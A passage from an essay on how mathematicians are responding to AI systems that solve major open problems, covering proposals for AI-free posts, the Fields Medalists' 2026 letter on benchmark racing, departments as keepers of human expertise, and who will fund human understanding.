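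This makes most sense if mathematics is an art, in which it matters who made the work. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Matt Baker quotes a colleague, Josephine Yu, who marvels at the human brains behind the papers she reads and feels that she is in conversation with people who lived centuries ago. She also says that if a favourite band released an album of AI-generated songs, she wouldn't buy it, though she understands that many people would.

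Reserved posts would also solve a problem individuals can't. If colleagues who use AI publish three times as many papers, a mathematician who avoids it will rarely win a job in open competition.

But many people need mathematics for its applications, and an engineer can't ignore a better algorithm just because AI discovered it. *Math after AI* makes this objection and also asks whether an AI-free paper could cite results that used AI. If not, few papers would qualify. Suppose AI contributed to only 10% of recent papers in a field, and a new paper builds on 20 recent papers from that field, chosen independently. The chance that none of the 20 used AI is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If such citations are allowed, AI-free papers still depend on AI.

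Departments would also struggle to enforce the rule. Koberda points out that a reader generally can't tell from a finished paper how much of the work AI did. A preference for AI-free papers would therefore favour authors who use AI and hide it. Koberda would leave each mathematician free to use AI extensively, sparingly or not at all. Bans on AI in student work are easier to defend, because a teacher can supervise an examination and the aim is for the student to learn. According to Fernandez del Castillo, a few departments have already introduced across-the-board bans.

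The harshest language comes from the mathematicians Abbes and Miller (2026). In *The AI Invasion Has Come for Mathematics*, they compare AI companies to an occupying power that extracts value from a territory and has no interest in its local economy. They think even a fraction of the money OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes problem would have been far better spent on human mathematicians. Yet they don't ask for a ban. They accept that generative AI is here to stay and want governments to guarantee fair access to powerful models. They compare this to access to journals, which rich universities can afford and poor ones often can't.

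Their complaint about money is reasonable as a statement of what society should value. But OpenAI was not choosing between agents and research grants, so mathematicians would probably not have received the money if it had cancelled the project. The demand for access is more practical, since a government can pay for it.

Rakhlin shares one of Weinreich's concerns, saying in the interview that delegating work to AI can "remove formative experiences". But he says AI also lets experienced researchers pursue questions that were technically out of their reach. He wants departments to judge researchers' contributions even if AI did "substantial parts of the work". By that standard, a paper deserves no extra credit just because its author avoided AI.

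### The Fields Medalists' letter

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medalists issued a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Cornelißen (2026), in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, lists signatories from Pierre Deligne, who won the medal in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won it in 2026. The medalists drafted the text within a week, and Terence Tao, one of the 25, acknowledged that this left no time for the broader consultation behind the Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement of principles on AI and mathematics. Tao (2026) invited others to sign, and a week later *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reported more than 7,000 signatures.

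The letter accepts that AI can solve major open problems. Its complaint is that companies use such problems as benchmarks, which the signatories consider harmful to mathematics. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the argument in detail:

1. Solving problems is a means to conceptual understanding. Famous problems served as landmarks because whoever solved one had usually found a new idea or method.
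2. Other mathematicians then explain and simplify the solution, until students can learn it from a textbook. This can take decades or even centuries.
3. Companies that compete to solve the most problems optimize the measure instead of the understanding it used to indicate. Turning out true-or-false verdicts ever faster may destroy the ground in which new ideas grow.
4. Hasty announcements leave too little time to write papers properly, extract the new ideas and cite earlier work, which leads to disputes over credit and plagiarism.
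5. Even when AI has a correct and original idea, mathematicians need to develop it and connect it with the rest of mathematics. Otherwise the field loses the chain through which one generation passes knowledge to the next.

The third step is a version of reward hacking. A mathematician who solved a famous problem almost always understood it, so the community could count solutions and get understanding as well. Tao said at a workshop on 4 September that solutions no longer reliably come with understanding, and that people with no expertise in a field are solving its problems. Baker quotes him as saying that solving a problem prematurely with AI can be a net negative for mathematics, particularly if nobody outside can see how the system solved it. Once a problem is solved, people no longer make the failed attempts that would have produced other ideas.

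The evidence for a net loss is mixed. The AI proof about unit distances helped mathematicians, who soon used its ideas to settle another problem, but Klainerman thinks they learn little about real fluids from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. A fair test would compare a few hundred problems that AI solved with a similar set that people solved, and count how often papers over the next several years used an idea from each solution.

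The letter's view of the purpose of mathematics is much older than language models. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, traces it to William Thurston, a Fields Medalist who asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, not how they prove theorems. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, cites the same aim to explain why he helped write the Leiden Declaration. Buckmaster, OpenAI's rival on the Navier–Stokes problem, told an audience at MIT in November that for mathematics to be important, "it has to have human understanding" (Chu, 2026, *Following the "mathocalypse," mathematicians consider the future*).

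Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees in Proofs and Prompts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks the medalists' objections "will not age well". He argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, as mathematicians accepted symbolic calculation, computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb. Interpreting what AI produces may likewise take many mathematicians working together. Nguyen's employer competes to solve these problems, but his account of the history is right. Long AI proofs still differ from earlier long proofs such as the classification of finite simple groups, where each part had an author who understood it. Many parts of a long AI proof have no such author, so mathematicians have to work out how to understand them from scratch.

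Collas also partly blames mathematicians. In his view, the economics of the field had led them to mistake theorems for the real product of their work long before anyone trained a model. Departments that hired people for their lists of theorems were already using the measure that the companies now optimize. If so, the problem would remain even if the companies stopped.

Rakhlin agrees with the medalists that having a solution is different from understanding it, but he doesn't adopt their fifth step. If universities shouldn't assume that abstraction will remain beyond AI, they also can't assume that people will always be needed to develop AI's ideas. AI might one day write the textbook too. People would then study mathematics because they wanted to understand it, since they would no longer be needed to develop the theorems.

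### Departments as keepers of expertise

Koberda proposes that mathematics departments see themselves less as producers of theorems and more as institutions that preserve human expertise and pass it on. He intends this purpose to hold even if AI eventually enters every part of the work.

His main argument is that experts provide redundancy. If AI makes a mistake, society needs people who can notice and overrule it. Airlines still depend on highly trained pilots, even though an autopilot can do much of the flying. Koberda also thinks that people who receive correct answers but can't question the systems behind them have given up part of their self-government.

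However, an expert's second opinion can make things worse once AI is much better than the expert. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expert catches 60% of AI's errors but also wrongly rejects 5% of its correct results. If AI is wrong in 200 cases out of 1,000, the expert misses 80 errors and rejects 40 correct results, so wrong decisions fall from 200 to 120. If AI is wrong in only 10 cases, the expert misses 4 errors and rejects about 50 correct results, so wrong decisions rise from 10 to about 54.

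Experts could still be very useful in the second case if their doubts led to another check instead of automatic rejection. They would flag about 56 of 1,000 results, and a reliable second check of those would leave only 4 errors. So Koberda's argument still holds, but the expert's role changes as AI improves. A mathematician may have good reason to doubt a proof but be unable to finish it herself, unlike pilots, who can take over because they know how to land the aircraft.

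Redundancy also doesn't require any particular number of mathematicians. Keeping 100 experts in a subfield, each with a 35-year career, takes about three new experts a year. If a quarter of new PhDs become such experts, that requires 11 or 12 doctorates a year. The United States awards about 2,000 doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics, according to Saunders, which on these assumptions is enough for about 175 subfields of that size. Whether that is too many depends on how many subfields society wants to maintain and how much other countries contribute.

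Koberda has other reasons to keep the profession. He imagines a growing body of verified theorems that almost nobody alive understands. In that world, curiosity, surprise and the excitement of shared discovery would be missing, and he considers each a loss in itself. He also thinks it reckless to dismantle the costly system of apprenticeship that universities already have and assume that someone could easily rebuild it later.

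This leaves students with much of the risk. A department that admits them mainly to preserve a tradition may benefit society while its graduates can't find work. Fernandez del Castillo tests proposals about AI in education by asking whether they show solidarity, by which he means a commitment to common interests and a shared future. A department that passed this test would tell applicants how uncertain academic careers have become and teach its students skills that other employers want.

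Rakhlin and Koberda both think that students need routine technical work, and neither assumes that AI will always have some weakness. Rakhlin's reason in the interview is mostly practical. He says that fundamentals may become more valuable "as the basis for using these tools well". Koberda wants students to become more than competent users of AI. He warns against reducing a mathematician's role to managing people or machines, and says that judgment has to come from knowing the mathematics oneself.

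### Using AI to explain results and build theories

*Math after AI* is the most welcoming of AI among these responses. Its author is very probably Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who writes much of the Windows on Theory blog and joined OpenAI in 2024. He therefore has a stake in the technology, but he argues mainly from the history of mathematics.

Mathematicians have not always valued new proofs most. In sixteenth-century Italy, mathematicians won jobs in equation-solving duels and kept their formulas secret. People remember Euclid and al-Khwarizmi largely for organizing what others had discovered. Today, researchers prize solutions to open problems partly because a solution is the easiest way to verify that someone has done something new and interesting. If AI takes over much of that work, mathematicians can value other contributions, and AI can help with those too. The post warns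 that anyone who hopes AI inherently can't pose problems, write exposition or build theories will be disappointed.

It also predicts that people will keep up with AI's discoveries. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics because earlier scientists found abstractions that compress centuries of work, and AI could compress its own discoveries too. People might not follow every step of a proof, just as nobody checks by hand that a computer has multiplied two large numbers correctly. Baker says he already uses AI to understand mathematical ideas better.

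Rakhlin's account of verification gives a reason to expect AI to improve more slowly at explanation than at proofs, since no program can check an explanation. Still, a department could test one within a day by giving half of a class an AI explanation of a theorem and the other half the usual textbook chapter, then asking everyone to prove a related result without help. Developers could train models on the results of many such tests, though far more slowly than with Lean.

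New theories can take decades to test. *Math after AI* cites G. H. Hardy, who wrote in 1940 that number theory had no military use and would probably have none for many years. Within four decades it had become a basis of public-key cryptography. Nobody could quickly measure the value of a theory that AI invented in 2026, any more than anyone could have measured number theory's value in 1940.

The post sensibly concludes from this delay that even if AI could do curiosity-driven research as well as people, we couldn't verify this in the near future. A society that replaced its mathematicians might not discover its mistake for forty years. This argument for keeping human researchers doesn't require them to be better than AI, and it applies as much to theoretical statistics as to number theory.

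Rakhlin and the post both say that problem formulation and abstraction may not remain human strengths. The post expresses more confidence that people will understand what AI discovers. In his answers on research and training, Rakhlin says only that students should learn to audit, reproduce and defend results, which they would need to do whether or not AI explained itself well.

### Who would pay for human understanding

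Saunders thinks the medalists' position should be judged by whether anyone will pay for people who can say what a result means and what to do next. He argues that someone will employ such people if they are valuable. If they aren't, he sees no reason to hold AI back so that mathematicians can adjust at their own pace, though he accepts that the letter mostly doesn't ask for that.

Markets are a poor guide to this value. A clear explanation of a theorem helps everyone who reads it, including people who paid nothing, so each company has reason to let somebody else fund it. Governments began funding pure research for reasons a single buyer would not have had. They may continue, but they will have to decide how much understanding they want when theorems are easy to produce.

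Both Baker and *Math after AI* mention chess, which people still play although computers long ago surpassed them. The example shows that people can enjoy an activity in which machines are better, but not that they can earn a living from it. Top chess players have spectators and sponsors, whereas a typical algebra paper has a few dozen readers.

Teaching is a better source of income. Baker notes that most universities employ many mathematicians mainly because so many undergraduates take mathematics courses, and he expects good teaching and exposition to count for more. He imagines some mathematicians managing AI systems, making their work more like a laboratory science, and others digesting and explaining AI discoveries, making theirs more like a liberal art. AI may become better than people at teaching too, so these jobs aren't guaranteed either.

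Baker also cites Gödel's theorem, which implies that even the best AI will never solve every mathematical problem. But nobody has shown that people can solve any problem that no possible machine could solve.

In statistics and engineering, more of the demand for research comes from outside the university. A hospital wants to know whether a drug works, and a city wants a bridge that stands. If AI meets these needs more reliably than people do, neither will pay a researcher for the pleasure of understanding the solution. They may still pay someone to decide which patients a study should include or how much risk a bridge's users should bear, because those choices depend on what people want as well as on the facts. A researcher who makes these choices needs enough technical knowledge to see what each would change, and she must be available to explain her reasons when the patients or the city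 ask.
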